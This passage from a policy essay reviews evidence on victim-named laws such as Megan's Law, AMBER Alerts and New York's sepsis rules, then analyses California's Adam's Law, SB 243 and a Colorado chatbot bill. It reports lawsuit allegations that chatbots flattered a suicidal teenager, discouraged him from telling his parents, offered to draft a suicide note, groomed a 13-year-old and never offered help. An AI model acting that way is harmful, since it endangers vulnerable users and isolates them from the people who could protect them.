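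But the two proposals also had different opponents. The Tokes case exposed flaws in the parole system, and the people who stood to lose from a stricter one were prisoners and former prisoners, who have little influence over legislators. Alianna's Alert was a safety law that put a duty on schools, and school districts pushed back. Even if race had not influenced legislators, the Tokes bill might have been easier to pass.

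### Families, legislators and types of crime

Campaigning probably favours families with time and money, because it can take years and a parent with savings and flexible work can keep going longer. But Fanarraga did not record what families could afford. There is also nothing to compare with the 71% who campaigned, because nobody knows how many other families campaigned unsuccessfully.

Legislators may be biased too. Boggs, who is white, said she could not deny that some implicit racial bias existed in the Ohio legislature, though she did not believe her colleagues judged these bills by the victim's ethnicity. Stephanie Howse, a Black representative from Cleveland, told the AP that the system had decided "who is more valuable than others". Neither view is easy to test with the existing counts, which include only laws that passed. They don't show whether the problem starts before the legislature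 votes, with few bills named after Black victims being introduced, or in the legislature, where such bills may fail or lose their names, as Alianna's Alert did.

Voters seem less likely to be the cause, since Socia's respondents did not favour bills named after white victims. However, most of the laws in these counts are much older than his survey.

Legislators may also respond more to certain crimes, whatever the victim's race. Slakoff and Fradella note that women and girls are much more likely to be victims of someone they know than of a stranger, although laws such as Megan's Law encourage people to fear strangers. If legislators mostly respond to attacks on children by strangers, they will leave out most victims of every race. They will leave out a larger share of Black victims only if those victims are less likely to die in such attacks, or if the attacks attract less attention when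 the victim is Black. The Ohio murders are one example of nearly the same type of crime leading to different outcomes.

### Following a case through both filters

The representation ratio is the product of two ratios, one for each filter. The first is a group's share of news coverage divided by its share of victims. The second is its share of named laws divided by its share of coverage.

If newspapers covered Black homicide victims as they covered missing Black women in Slakoff and Fradella's sample, the first ratio would be 0.58, and the second would have to be about 0.21 to give an overall ratio of 0.12. Most of the loss would then happen after the news coverage, among families, lobbyists and legislators. But if the first ratio were 0.2, the second would be 0.6, and news coverage would be the main cause. If coverage favoured Black victims, as it did with police shootings, the stage after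 coverage would have to account for more than the whole gap.

Nobody knows which of these is closest, because no study here follows the same cases through both news coverage and lawmaking. The studies by Sommers and by Slakoff and Fradella started with missing people and looked only at news coverage. Those by Kulig and Cullen, the AP and Fanarraga started with existing laws, mostly about violent crime, and traced them back to the victims. The two groups of studies cover different people, harms and years, so multiplying their results together can only illustrate the problem.

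A researcher could start with bills named after victims, including those that failed or lost their names, and match each one to several similar killings that led to no bill. The researcher could then compare how much coverage each case received, whether the family campaigned, and who the victim was. This would be more practical than following every killing in a state from the start, which would be slow because named laws are so rare. If one killing in 5,000 led to such a law, a researcher would have to track 10,000 killings to find two. Epidemiologists use this method, called a case-control study, to look for the causes of rare diseases.

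## What did earlier victim-named laws achieve?

Researchers have mostly evaluated a few famous victim-named laws about sex offenders and missing children, and have found disappointing results. Some safety laws have done better, especially New York's rules on treating sepsis. The safety laws are the closer comparison for AI statutes, which mostly put duties on companies, but far fewer people have studied them.

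### Police registers and public notification

People now use "Megan's Law" loosely for two policies, registration and notification. Registration requires people convicted of sex offences to give the police their addresses and other details. Notification means that the authorities pass those details on to the public. The Wetterling Act required registers, and the federal Megan's Law added notification. Both acts are named after murdered children, so the naming can't explain why one policy might work better than the other.

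Prescott and Rockoff (2011), in *Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?*, examined registration and notification separately, using about 328,000 reported sex offences in 15 states. They compared monthly offence rates with the dates each state's laws took effect. Legislatures had often passed these laws quickly after one notorious crime, at a time when sex offences were becoming less common. This helped the study because the dates depended more on when a particular crime happened than on whether offending was rising.

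The registers also differed in size. Massachusetts applied its law to old convictions and began with nearly 8,000 people on its register, while Michigan's register started empty. When a register is empty, any immediate drop in crime from a notification law must come from unregistered people, who may fear public exposure if they are caught. Any effect on registered offenders should grow as the register does.

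The 15 states averaged 9.17 reported sex offences a year per 10,000 people. Each extra registered offender per 10,000 people was associated with about 0.1 fewer offences, or 1%. For a register of average size, about 16 people per 10,000, registration alone reduced offences by 1.21, or 13%, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The fall was mainly in offences against people the offender knew, such as friends and neighbours, and offenders did not seem to switch to strangers.

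Notification had a more complicated effect. If R is the number of registered offenders per 10,000 people, the estimated change in yearly offences per 10,000 people is

−1.171 + 0.082 × R

Notification deters people who are not registered, but the estimates suggest that it makes registered offenders more likely to offend again. The two effects cancel out when about 14 people per 10,000 are registered, slightly below the average. Notification prevented about 0.78 offences with a small register of 4.7 people per 10,000 and added 0.14 with an average one, though that increase is indistinguishable from zero.

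Prescott and Rockoff think that public exposure leaves offenders with less to lose. Surveys of registered offenders make this plausible, since many reported losing jobs or homes and some reported assaults. But their study inferred registered people's behaviour from overall crime rates and estimates of each register's size in a given month, rather than following the people themselves, so the evidence of harm is indirect.

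### Following people after release

In *Megan's Law: Assessing the Practical and Monetary Efficacy*, Zgoba, Witt and colleagues (2008) tracked a random sample of 550 men released from New Jersey prisons between 1990 and 2000 after serving time for sex crimes, checking their records over about six and a half years. Of the men released before Megan's Law, 10% were rearrested for another sex crime, compared with 7.6% of those released afterwards. The law made no clear difference to the rearrest rate, how soon the men were rearrested or what kind of sex crime they committed.

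The report concludes that the law had "no demonstrable effect" on sexual reoffending. That is correct, but it doesn't mean that the law had no effect. The two percentages represent about 30 men and 19 men. A difference of this size could easily be due to chance, but the true effect could be anything from a fall of about seven percentage points to a rise of two.

Arrests for sex offences across New Jersey fell faster after 1994, but they were already falling before the law, and only nine of the 21 counties followed the statewide pattern. In 1998 the state also began confining some of the offenders it considered most dangerous beyond the end of their sentences, which may have contributed to the faster fall.

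Fifteen counties reported spending almost $4 million on the law in 2007, or about $680 for each case they handled. The researchers found this hard to justify. Nobody had shown that the law prevented any assaults on children, though the spending would be modest if it prevented even a few.

Washington State's earlier law is a useful comparison because it introduced notification in 1990 but was not named after a victim. Researchers there found no significant difference in sex-crime arrests after four and a half years between high-risk offenders subject to notification (19%) and similar offenders who were not (22%). Those subject to notification were arrested sooner, so the public or the police may have been detecting new crimes faster. Faster arrests can prevent further crimes, but not the one that led to the arrest.

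Registers can also achieve little even when they work well. Only 24% of the New Jersey sample had an earlier arrest for a sex crime, so no register could have warned anyone about most of these men before the crime that sent them to prison. Nearly half had offended against a family member, and only 16% against a stranger. In New York, first-time offenders accounted for over 95% of arrests for sex offences, so even a register that stopped every convicted offender from being arrested again would have prevented fewer than 5% of those arrests.

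### Putting the studies together

According to Fanarraga's summary, a literature review by Welchans had found no evidence by 2005 that Megan's Law reduced repeat sexual assaults. Zgoba and Mitchell (2021), in *The effectiveness of Sex Offender Registration and Notification*, reached a similar conclusion from 18 studies published over 25 years. The average odds ratio, where a figure below 1 means less reoffending under these laws, was 0.96, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.35.

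That range includes both a substantial benefit and substantial harm. Of the individual studies, seven found less reoffending, five found more and six found no clear difference. One study reported that the odds of reoffending were more than 25 times as high under registration and notification. It is hard to believe that the law caused a difference that large, and this result strongly affects the average.

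Recalculating without that study gives an odds ratio of about 0.78, a statistically significant reduction. Also excluding the most extreme study in the other direction gives about 0.85, which could be due to chance. The claim that these laws have no effect therefore depends more on one unusual result than the article's firm conclusion suggests.

There are also good reasons to doubt the apparent reduction. Several of the studies compared people released before and after a law, when crime in general was falling. The analysis did not exclude studies with weak designs, and it mixed sexual reoffending with other crimes. Its stated total of 474,640 released offenders is wrong, because it mistakenly counts as people the 328,260 reported offences in Prescott and Rockoff's study. The real number is closer to 146,000.

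The evidence slightly favours confidential police registers over public ones. It does not justify confidence that public notification protects children, and the case for putting ever more people on a public register is especially weak.

### Sorting offenders by the wrong measure

The Adam Walsh Act of 2006 tried to standardise these registers. It sorts people into three tiers, mainly by the crime they were convicted of, and Tier 3 has the strictest duties. For example, sexual contact with a child under 13 puts someone in Tier 3.

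Zgoba, Miner and colleagues (2012), in *A Multi-State Recidivism Study Using Static-99R and Static-2002 Risk Scores*, tested whether people in higher tiers were more likely to reoffend, using records on 1,789 people released from prisons in Minnesota, New Jersey, Florida and South Carolina. About 5% were rearrested for a sex crime within five years and 10% within ten.

The federal tiers did not predict who would reoffend. In Florida, the only one of the four states that the federal government had certified as complying with the act, Tier 3 offenders were less likely to reoffend than Tier 2 offenders. The states' own classifications and standard risk scores, which use facts such as age and criminal history, both predicted reoffending better than the federal tiers.

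The study does not fully test the tiers, because fewer than 1% of the sample were in Tier 1. Most people in that tier commit lesser offences and never go to a state prison. But 69% of the sample were in Tier 3, so the act gave police little help in deciding which people leaving prison to watch most closely.

The severity of a crime and the risk that the offender will repeat it are separate questions. Confusing them is an understandable mistake in a law written in memory of a murdered six-year-old, because the worst crimes seem to call for the closest supervision. Age, for example, mattered in the study: older offenders were less likely to reoffend, whether the researchers used their age at the offence, at sentencing or at release. Legislators could justify longer punishment for a worse crime as a matter of justice, but they presented the register as a way to prevent further crimes.

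Newer evidence from Michigan supports the same conclusion. *How public registries obscure sexual recidivism risk* (2026) examined all 45,145 people on the state's register. Between 3% and 5% committed another sex offence within five years, and 10% within twenty. The risk fell the longer someone lived in the community without offending. About half of the 35,000 registered people living in the community were no more likely to commit another sex offence than a man in the general population was to commit a first one.

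Hanson et al (2025), in the manuscript of the same study, argue that these people make it harder to notice the minority who are dangerous. They recommend spending on supervision and treatment for people at high risk instead. Prescott and Rockoff found that notification reduced crime only where few people were registered, so their figures also support a shorter register.

### AMBER Alerts and "crime control theater"

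An AMBER Alert can help only if the public hears about an abduction in time. According to McGill University's *How Many Lives Do Amber Alerts Really Save?*, a 1997 American report found that three-quarters of abducted children who are murdered die within three hours. In 2021, police issued fewer than a third of alerts within three hours of the child going missing. Recoveries that resulted from an alert took fifteen and a half hours on average.

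The criminologist Timothy Griffin has published most of the research on AMBER Alerts. *AMBER Alert Effectiveness Reexamined* (Griffin, Williams and Kadleck, 2022) used news reports to study 472 alerts issued between 2012 and 2015. The best predictor of whether a child came home safely was the abductor's relationship to the child. Most abductors are parents or other relatives, often in a custody dispute, and they rarely intend to kill the child.

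Griffin and colleagues also compared safe recoveries in which the alert had helped, for instance because someone recognised a car, with safe recoveries in which it had played no part. The cases looked much alike, which suggests that most of the children the alert helped would also have survived without it. In *An empirical examination of AMBER Alert 'successes'*, Griffin had earlier reviewed 333 recoveries that officials had celebrated and found that few involved a clear threat to the child's life.

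Critics call the system "crime control theater", meaning a policy that appears to control crime but doesn't. Such policies usually follow a horrifying case, seem to offer a simple solution and are awkward to oppose, so they can stay in place for years without evidence that they work. They may also do harm that their supporters overlook. A public hunt might make a custody dispute more dangerous, and a parent whose missing child does not qualify may feel that the police are withholding something that would save the child.

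Defenders point to the children recovered because of an alert. The US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs counts 1,312 by the end of 2025, including at least 252 through alerts sent to phones. In 2008 the Associated Press reported that states used very different criteria. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children replied in *Statement to Correct and Respond to the Associated Press Story* (2008) that the article wrongly made the programme seem flawed.

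The two sides mostly agree about how often AMBER Alerts help. NBC Connecticut reported that in 2023 an alert directly led to 49 of the 183 recoveries in AMBER Alert cases, or 27%. Griffin's research found a rate of around 25%. The two sides disagree about what would have happened to those children without the alerts.

An Ontario police officer who debated Griffin gave a better defence of the alerts than the national total. He argued that they are meant to prevent any criminal harm, not just murder, and that police can't reliably judge an abductor's intentions during an emergency. "We can't waste time on what-ifs," he said. Alerts also sometimes cause abductors to give up. In 11 of the 49 successes in 2023, the abductor released the child after hearing the alert.

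Griffin's method could also miss a few saved lives. If alerts prevented three murders in every hundred successful cases, those cases would still look much like the others on average. News reports can't show what an abductor would have done with more time. The research is strong evidence against the claim that alerts routinely save lives, but it does not show that they never do.

"Theater" therefore seems too harsh for a system that returns dozens of children a year at a fairly low cost, even if most were not in mortal danger. The word fits the publicity better than the alerts. The case behind the law was a murder by an unknown man, but the system mostly helps to find children taken by people they know. Police could issue alerts faster, but they would have less time to check whether a child had been abducted, and people may start to ignore alerts if too many are false.

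### The Brady Act helped a different group

The Brady Act of 1993 required licensed gun dealers to run background checks and observe a waiting period before selling a handgun. Like a safety law, it imposes duties on businesses, but it works by keeping guns from certain individuals. Its supporters mostly presented it as a law against violent crime.

According to Fanarraga, Ludwig and Cook studied deaths from 1985 to 1997, controlling for age, race, poverty, urban residence and alcohol consumption. They found no reduction in homicides or in suicides overall, but gun suicides fell among people aged 55 and over.

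A waiting period could have this effect because it delays someone who wants to buy a gun during a crisis. It would do less to stop a criminal who gets a gun from a friend or an unlicensed seller, since the act's requirements applied only to licensed dealers. The finding still needs some caution, because checking several outcomes and age groups makes it more likely that one will differ by chance, and a fall in gun suicides saves fewer lives if some people use another method.

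If the finding is right, the law mainly helped older people at risk of suicide, who had little in common with James Brady. An evaluation that counted only shootings like the one that prompted the act would have missed this benefit. Similarly, an AI law written after a teenager's suicide might mostly help adults, or reduce a harm other than suicide.

### Safety laws

New York's sepsis rules have the best evidence of success. In 2012, 12-year-old Rory Staunton cut his arm in a school gym and developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An emergency department sent him home, and he died a few days later. In 2013 New York adopted rules, now known as Rory's Regulations, that require hospitals to follow protocols for recognising and treating sepsis quickly and to report their results to the state.

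*Association Between State-Mandated Protocolized Sepsis Care and In-hospital Mortality Among Adults With Sepsis* (Kahn et al., 2019) compared New York with four states without such rules, using records of about a million hospital admissions between 2011 and 2015. Sepsis deaths were falling in the other states too, so comparing New York only with its own past would have exaggerated the rules' effect. By the tenth quarter after the rules began, mortality in New York was 3.2 percentage points lower than the trend in the other states would predict.

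That is about three lives saved for every hundred adults admitted with sepsis, a very large effect for a regulation. New York started with higher mortality than the other states, so it may have had more room to improve, and hospitals may have begun to diagnose milder cases. The comparison is still stronger than most of those for sex-offender registers. It covers adults, although the law is named after a child.

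The Virginia Graeme Baker Pool and Spa Safety Act of 2007 addressed a simpler danger. Graeme Baker, aged seven, drowned in 2002 when the suction from a hot tub's drain held her underwater. The act required public pools and spas to fit drain covers that prevent this, and some to install a backup system. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency responsible, has reported no such child deaths in public pools or spas since the requirements took effect in December 2008.

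Such deaths were already rare, about one a year across all pools and spas. If public pools had averaged one every two years, the chance of ten years without one would be under 1%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But several hundred American children drown in pools each year, nearly all from other causes. The act seems to have almost eliminated a very small part of the problem. Graeme Baker was a granddaughter of James Baker, a former secretary of state, so her family had far better access to Congress than most families whose children drown.

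The rules that followed Danny Keysar's death are harder to assess. Since 2011 they have banned shops from selling cribs with a side that slides down, a design the commission had linked to at least 32 infant deaths over the previous decade. Banning a design that can trap a baby very probably saves some lives. But families kept using old cribs, manufacturers had already recalled millions, and most infants who die in their sleep die for reasons unrelated to the crib's construction. A fall in total deaths would therefore be weak evidence that the rules worked.

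Limits on doctors' hours had a much less certain effect. Libby Zion, 18, died in a New York hospital in 1984 under the care of junior doctors working very long shifts. Her father campaigned for change, and in 1989 the state limited junior doctors to an average of 80 hours a week. State inspectors found in 1998 that hospitals had widely ignored the limit for years. A similar national limit followed in 2003.

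*Mortality Among Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries in the First 2 Years Following ACGME Resident Duty Hour Reform* (Volpp et al., 2007) examined 8.5 million hospital admissions from before and after the national limits on trainee doctors' hours. Mortality did not improve or worsen more in hospitals with many trainee doctors than in those with few. Tired doctors make mistakes, but shorter shifts mean more handovers, in which information can get lost. It was also never clear that her doctors' exhaustion caused Zion's death. A dangerous combination of drugs and poor supervision may have mattered more.

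The limits may still be worth having if they let doctors sleep more and improve their lives without harming patients. But that benefit is not good evidence that legislators correctly identified what went wrong in the case that prompted the law.

### A duty on phone companies

The Kelsey Smith Acts resemble AI laws more than most victim-named laws do because they put a duty on technology companies. A man abducted Kelsey Smith, 18, from a shop's car park in Overland Park, Kansas, in 2007. Her phone company took about four days to give police the phone's location, and searchers then found her body within an hour. Federal law allowed companies to disclose a location in an emergency but did not require them to. Kansas required this in 2009, and more than twenty states have passed similar laws.

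The acts fix an obvious problem, but nobody seems to have compared what happens to missing people in states with and without these laws. Police can describe individual rescues, as they can for AMBER Alerts, but in many of the rescues under these acts, the company might have disclosed the location voluntarily. Smith was probably dead within hours, so even a fairly quick disclosure might have come too late.

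Evaluating the acts would require a record of every emergency request, including how long the company took to respond, whether the person was in danger and whether the police found anyone. Requests made when there was no emergency matter because they can expose people who do not want to be found. The acts require companies to hand over locations, but they generally do not create a public record of the requests. Without one, legislators can't tell how many lives the acts save or how often police misuse them.

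### What the successful laws had in common

The clearest successes dealt with causes that experts already understood. Engineers knew how a drain could trap a swimmer, and doctors knew that sepsis becomes more dangerous when treatment is delayed. The victim's case drew attention to a remedy that would also work for other people. Sex offender registers had a weaker basis, because most offenders had no earlier conviction for a sex crime and it was unclear what neighbours should do with the information.

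Legislators need not wait until they fully understand a harm, because a rule can help produce the missing knowledge if it requires companies or institutions to record what happens. New York's hospitals had to report how they treated sepsis and whether patients survived, so the state could check whether the protocols were working. By contrast, the number of people on a register is easy to count but does not measure whether children are safer.

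Enforcement matters too, but funding it can't make a mistaken rule work. New York's limit on doctors' hours achieved little while hospitals ignored it, and Tennessee could not enforce Amelia's Law without monitors. New Jersey's prosecutors had staff and a growing budget for Megan's Law, but the evaluation still found no clear benefit.

Legislators have revised sex-offender laws many times, mostly by adding people and restrictions. By 2021 more than 935,000 people were on American registers. Congress introduced the Adam Walsh Act's tiers without first testing whether they predicted reoffending, although several states already had classifications that worked better. Revision helps only if someone measures the results and legislators are willing to remove the parts that fail. Removing them is particularly difficult when a law is named after a child, because doing so can look like a betrayal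 of the child.

These conditions come from only a handful of laws, so they are reasonable hypotheses rather than rules. Safety laws may also look better partly because their aims were narrower. Covering a drain is much easier than preventing sexual abuse, and a punitive law with an equally narrow aim might do just as well.

### The laws that nobody evaluated

The laws with published evaluations are not a fair sample of all victim-named laws. Fanarraga notes that researchers have concentrated on the best-known ones, and most of the 47 federal laws in her study do not appear in these evaluations. Federal grants paid for the New Jersey study and the four-state study of the Adam Walsh tiers, and a minor safety rule is unlikely to attract such funding.

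The research is probably biased in different directions for the two kinds of law. Sex-offender registers are controversial and burden hundreds of thousands of people, so critics have strong reasons to look for failures. Arrest records also make reoffending fairly easy to study. If less controversial punitive laws work better, the published research would make punitive laws as a whole look less effective than they are.

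For safety laws, the bias may run in the opposite direction. Rory's Regulations required hospitals to collect the data needed for an evaluation, and a legislature that plans to measure results may also write better rules. Badly designed safety laws are less likely to produce data that could reveal their flaws. Other safety laws may work well without anyone noticing. Kari's Law, for instance, should let more people reach 911 from a hotel room, but nobody has a reason to record that the law helped when a call connects normally.

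## Who writes the text, and does it fit the harm?

Adam's Law does not take effect until January 2027, so nobody can evaluate its results yet, but its text can be compared with the case behind it. In their complaint, Adam Raine's parents blame the design of ChatGPT as well as particular replies. They allege that it stored personal details about him, flattered him and imitated human empathy, which led him to depend on it. They also allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in them and offered to draft a suicide note, that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but nobody intervened, and that the company rushed its safety testing before releasing the version he used. OpenAI denies responsibility, and the allegations remain unproven.

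The table compares these allegations with the enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces.

| Provision | What Adam's Law requires | Facts alleged in the Raine case | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis referral | A clear referral to a crisis service within the chat | He discussed suicide with ChatGPT, which OpenAI says urged him over 100 times to seek help | Partly answers the case |
| Notice to parents | In an imminent crisis, either tell a linked parent or connect the child to a crisis line | Nobody alerted his parents | Partly answers the case |
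| Default settings | No memory of past chats, no push notifications, and limits of one hour per session and two hours a day | He came to rely on ChatGPT, which stored personal details | Answers the case |
| Harmful outputs | Reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of output | ChatGPT flattered him and discouraged him from telling his parents | Answers the case |
| Age assurance | Determine each user's age or protect everyone as a child | He was 16 | Answers the case, by triggering the other protections |
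| Advertising limits | No adverts targeted with personal information from a child's chats | None | Goes beyond it |
| Risk assessments | Assess and reduce risks to children before release | OpenAI rushed its safety testing | Answers the case |
| Audits | An independent audit every two years | None, though his parents asked the court to order audits | Goes beyond it |
| Incident reporting | Channels for the public to report risks to the company and the attorney general | None, and his parents did not know there was anything to report | Goes beyond it |
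| Private right of action | A harmed child, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue over the main protections | His parents were already suing under older law | Goes beyond it |

The rules on harmful outputs fit the complaint most closely. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, discouraging a child from sharing a health or safety concern with an adult, flattering the child excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The rules also cover simulated romance and requests for gifts, which are unrelated to Raine's case.

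When there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, the enacted text lets the company either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to the 988 crisis line. A company that always chooses the crisis line can comply without telling any parent, although Senator Steve Padilla's office described the bill as requiring parental notice.

If a company knows from a child's conversations that the child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must also notify a parent, if practicable, and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. The complaint alleges that Adam Raine told ChatGPT about earlier suicide attempts, so the company might have had to notify his parents under this duty while he was still alive. That would depend on what counts as knowing, and the law does not specify whether an automatic flag that no employee reads is enough. Families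 can't use the new right to sue over a breach of this duty.

The Raines asked the court to make ChatGPT end conversations automatically when a user discussed methods of suicide, and to require refusals that no user could get around. Adam's Law contains neither requirement. It requires reasonable measures against encouragement and leaves companies to work out how to respond. That may be sensible, since abruptly ending a conversation could leave a suicidal teenager feeling more alone.

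Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A family can recover actual damages, but emotional harm counts only if the distress is serious. Adam's Law leaves older legal claims in place, so it shouldn't prevent suits like the Raines'.

The law's duties take effect over several years. Age assurance starts in January 2027, most protections for children start that July, and the attorney general's reporting channel must open by January 2028. Companies have until January 2029 to complete their first audit, and those with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. A smaller company such as Character.AI, whose product features in several other families' lawsuits, could therefore avoid an audit until then if its revenue stays under the threshold.

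### What the amendments removed

Earlier drafts of Adam's Law were stronger in some ways. According to summaries published by CalMatters (2026), one version required companies to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk of harm to a minor, a general duty that could have covered dangers nobody had thought to list. Earlier versions also let families seek punitive damages, which punish a company in addition to compensating the victim, and required the attorney general to publish a yearly report on the audits.

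The enacted law has none of these. Full audit reports stay confidential, though companies must post a high-level summary online and the attorney general can request the full version for cause. The drafts don't show who asked for each change, and some may have been necessary to get the bill signed.

Such changes are easy to miss. GovBuddy's summary of the bill, marked as verified five days after Governor Newsom signed it, still describes annual risk assessments and the yearly public report, though neither is in the statute printed further down the same page.

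### SB 243 and the meaning of "companion chatbot"

California's first chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), fits the Raine case less well. It gives companies two duties that protect users of any age. A company must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. It must also maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts.

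If a company knew a user was a minor, it also had to disclose that they were talking to an AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. These rules seem better suited to a child who falls for an artificial character. Nothing in the Raine complaint suggests that Adam mistook ChatGPT for a person, and a reminder every three hours is a very mild response to dependence. The suicide protocol is more relevant, but OpenAI says ChatGPT was already recommending help, so its referral requirement might have changed little.

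Either law applies to ChatGPT only if it meets their shared definition of a companion chatbot. Such a chatbot must give adaptive, human-like responses and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. The definition depends on what a product can do, regardless of how it is marketed. The lawyers Eichen and Leong conclude that it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. SB 243 excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but people use ChatGPT for much more than that.

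A company could still cite the legislature's own documents to support a narrower reading. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 243 contrasted ChatGPT and Google's Gemini with services explicitly marketed as companions, such as Replika. The California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) described companion chatbots as systems marketed specifically for emotional support or simulated relationships. The statute's wording should count for more than either analysis, and it would be odd for a law named after Adam Raine to exclude the product he used. But legislators could have removed the doubt by adding a sentence on general-purpose chatbots.

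Sources also disagree about when SB 243 took effect. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, give 1 July 2027, while Eichen and Leong give 1 January 2026. The earlier date is right for everything except the duty to send the state an annual report, including the number of crisis referrals, which starts in July 2027. The other provisions have no date of their own, and California statutes normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them.

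Adam's Law deletes SB 243's rules for users known to be minors and replaces them with stricter ones. The deletion seems to take effect in January 2027, but most of the replacements don't start until July. For six months, California may have fewer specific protections for children using chatbots than before. The suicide protocol and the basic disclosure rule stay in force throughout.

Adults get the second law's new protections only if a company chooses to treat every user as a child instead of determining ages. They keep the protocol, the disclosure rule and SB 243's right to sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

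Governing reported that SB 243 lost the support of a national association of paediatricians and some online safety advocates as legislators narrowed it. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, complained of "industry-led changes" and said legislators had not accepted her side's edits. Their criticism looks fairly well founded, since within a year the legislature had replaced every rule in SB 243 that was specific to known minors.

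### Do vivid cases make bad rules?

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer examined a general version of this problem in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006). Common-law judges make rules while deciding particular disputes, and they may assume that the future disputes a rule governs will resemble the one in front of them. If that case is unusual, a rule that fits it will fit most others badly. Schauer was writing about courts. A legislature can study as many cases as it likes before acting, but it can make the same mistake if it begins with one death.

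Parental alerts show how this could happen. In hindsight, almost everyone would want the company to have alerted Adam Raine's parents. But suppose a million teenagers use a chatbot, and 100 of them are in immediate danger in a given week. If a detector finds 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, it would also produce about 1,000 false alerts. Only about one alert in 12 would concern a teenager in danger.

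Those numbers are invented, and 90 warnings may justify worrying 1,000 families. But false alerts have harms that Raine's case doesn't show. Some teenagers would stop confiding in the chatbot, which might be their only outlet, and others have parents who would react violently. Whoever drafted Adam's Law evidently considered the second problem, because the law says a company should not notify a parent if this would risk serious harm to the child.

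The table also counts against a simple version of Schauer's worry, since four of the ten provisions have no clear basis in the case. The law draws on bills that two of its authors had introduced before Adam Raine died, which may be why it is broader than one family's story. Later amendments narrowed the law by removing the general duty to avoid unreasonable risks. That left a list of specific dangers, which is more likely to reflect the cases legislators already knew about.

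Those who defend making law from cases reply that a single case can expose a fault nobody had looked for. Raine's case supports this too. On the day his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could degrade over long ones. A legislator who tested ChatGPT with a few alarming messages would probably have seen it recommend a crisis line and concluded that it was safe.

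OpenAI wrote that it had learned over time that its safeguards could weaken, so it presumably knew something about the problem before the lawsuit. The case did more to inform legislators than to uncover the fault. Adam's Law now addresses the problem by limiting sessions to an hour and by requiring companies to guard against weakening safeguards before they turn on memory by default for 16- and 17-year-olds. SB 243 had no comparable provisions. Legislators also learned from the Raine case that a product offered for homework could become a companion.

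Schauer's argument and the reply can both be right because they concern different stages of making a law. One case can be enough to show that a safeguard fails, but lawmakers need other evidence to judge how often it fails and how a remedy would affect everyone else.

### Do the required measures work?

There is some evidence on a few of the measures, mostly from products other than chatbots. A randomised trial by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) tested crisis referrals on users of an online peer-support service who seemed to be in crisis. Those who also completed a short exercise about their reasons for not wanting to use the referral were 23% more likely to report using a crisis service than those who received only the referral. The wording and design of a referral therefore matter, but Adam's Law requires only that it be clear and timely. The trial did not measure whether fewer people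 attempted suicide.

Time limits have a less encouraging record. From 2019, China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle et al., 2023) analysed billions of hours of play and found no credible sign that heavy gaming had fallen. The data covered players of all ages, so the study could have missed a fall among children. California's limits apply separately to each company, so a teenager who has used up two hours on one chatbot can open another company's.

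Many of the protections also depend on parents. Parents can receive a crisis alert only if their account is linked to the child's, and few may set this up. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on at the end of 2022. Adam's Law handles this well in one respect, because a child with no linked parent keeps the strict default settings and nobody can change them.

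Age assurance is less secure. For chatbot apps, companies can mostly rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji explain that this signal is based on the age a person enters when setting up the device, without having to show identification. For browsers, Eichen and Leong report that California's proposed regulations reject self-declared ages and allow methods such as facial analysis. A child whose phone has the wrong birth date could therefore lose every protection in the app but might keep them on the website.

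Adam's Law could still work. Several of its measures address causes that seem likely to matter, and a company that tests a chatbot for harm before release could fix problems that no parent could spot. But these measures are less well established than the sepsis protocols or drain covers that made earlier safety laws successful. The audits could help, because auditors must document how companies tested their own safeguards, but the first may not arrive until 2029.

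### Colorado's bill and Juliana Peralta

Colorado Newsline's *Parents say Colorado chatbot bill wouldn’t do enough to protect kids* reported that Cynthia Montoya testified against a bill to regulate chatbots and said, "No bill is better than this bill." Her 13-year-old daughter, Juliana Peralta, from Colorado, took her own life in November 2023, less than three months after joining Character.AI. Montoya told legislators that a chatbot had groomed Juliana "much like a human pedophile would". She said Juliana then told another chatbot more than 50 times that she wanted to take her life, and it never offered help or alerted anyone.

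The bill, HB 26-1263, had bipartisan sponsors in Representatives Sean Camacho and Javier Mabrey and Senators Iman Jodeh and John Carson. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the bill requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is AI, estimate users' ages, and have a protocol for prompts about suicide or self-harm. For known minors, companies must take technically feasible measures against explicit sexual content and statements that simulate emotional dependence. They can't offer minors points or rewards for using a chatbot more.

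As written, these rules address much of what Montoya described, though the legislature's summary includes no duty to alert a parent. They also cover more products than California's. Tobey and colleagues note that most states restrict their laws to bots that have human-like features and sustain relationships, while Colorado's covers bots that simulate human conversation.

Montoya objected mainly to the standard companies had to meet. The bill originally required "reasonable measures". Camacho called this a well-known legal standard and compared it to a landlord's duty to keep a home habitable. Antonia Merzon of Blue Rising, an advocacy group, replied that operators would decide for themselves what was reasonable. Camacho then changed the wording to "technically feasible", as the Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment* records. The Center Square's *Colorado House advances bill restricting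 AI chatbots* reports that the sponsors offered the new wording in reply to a similar complaint from a Republican member.

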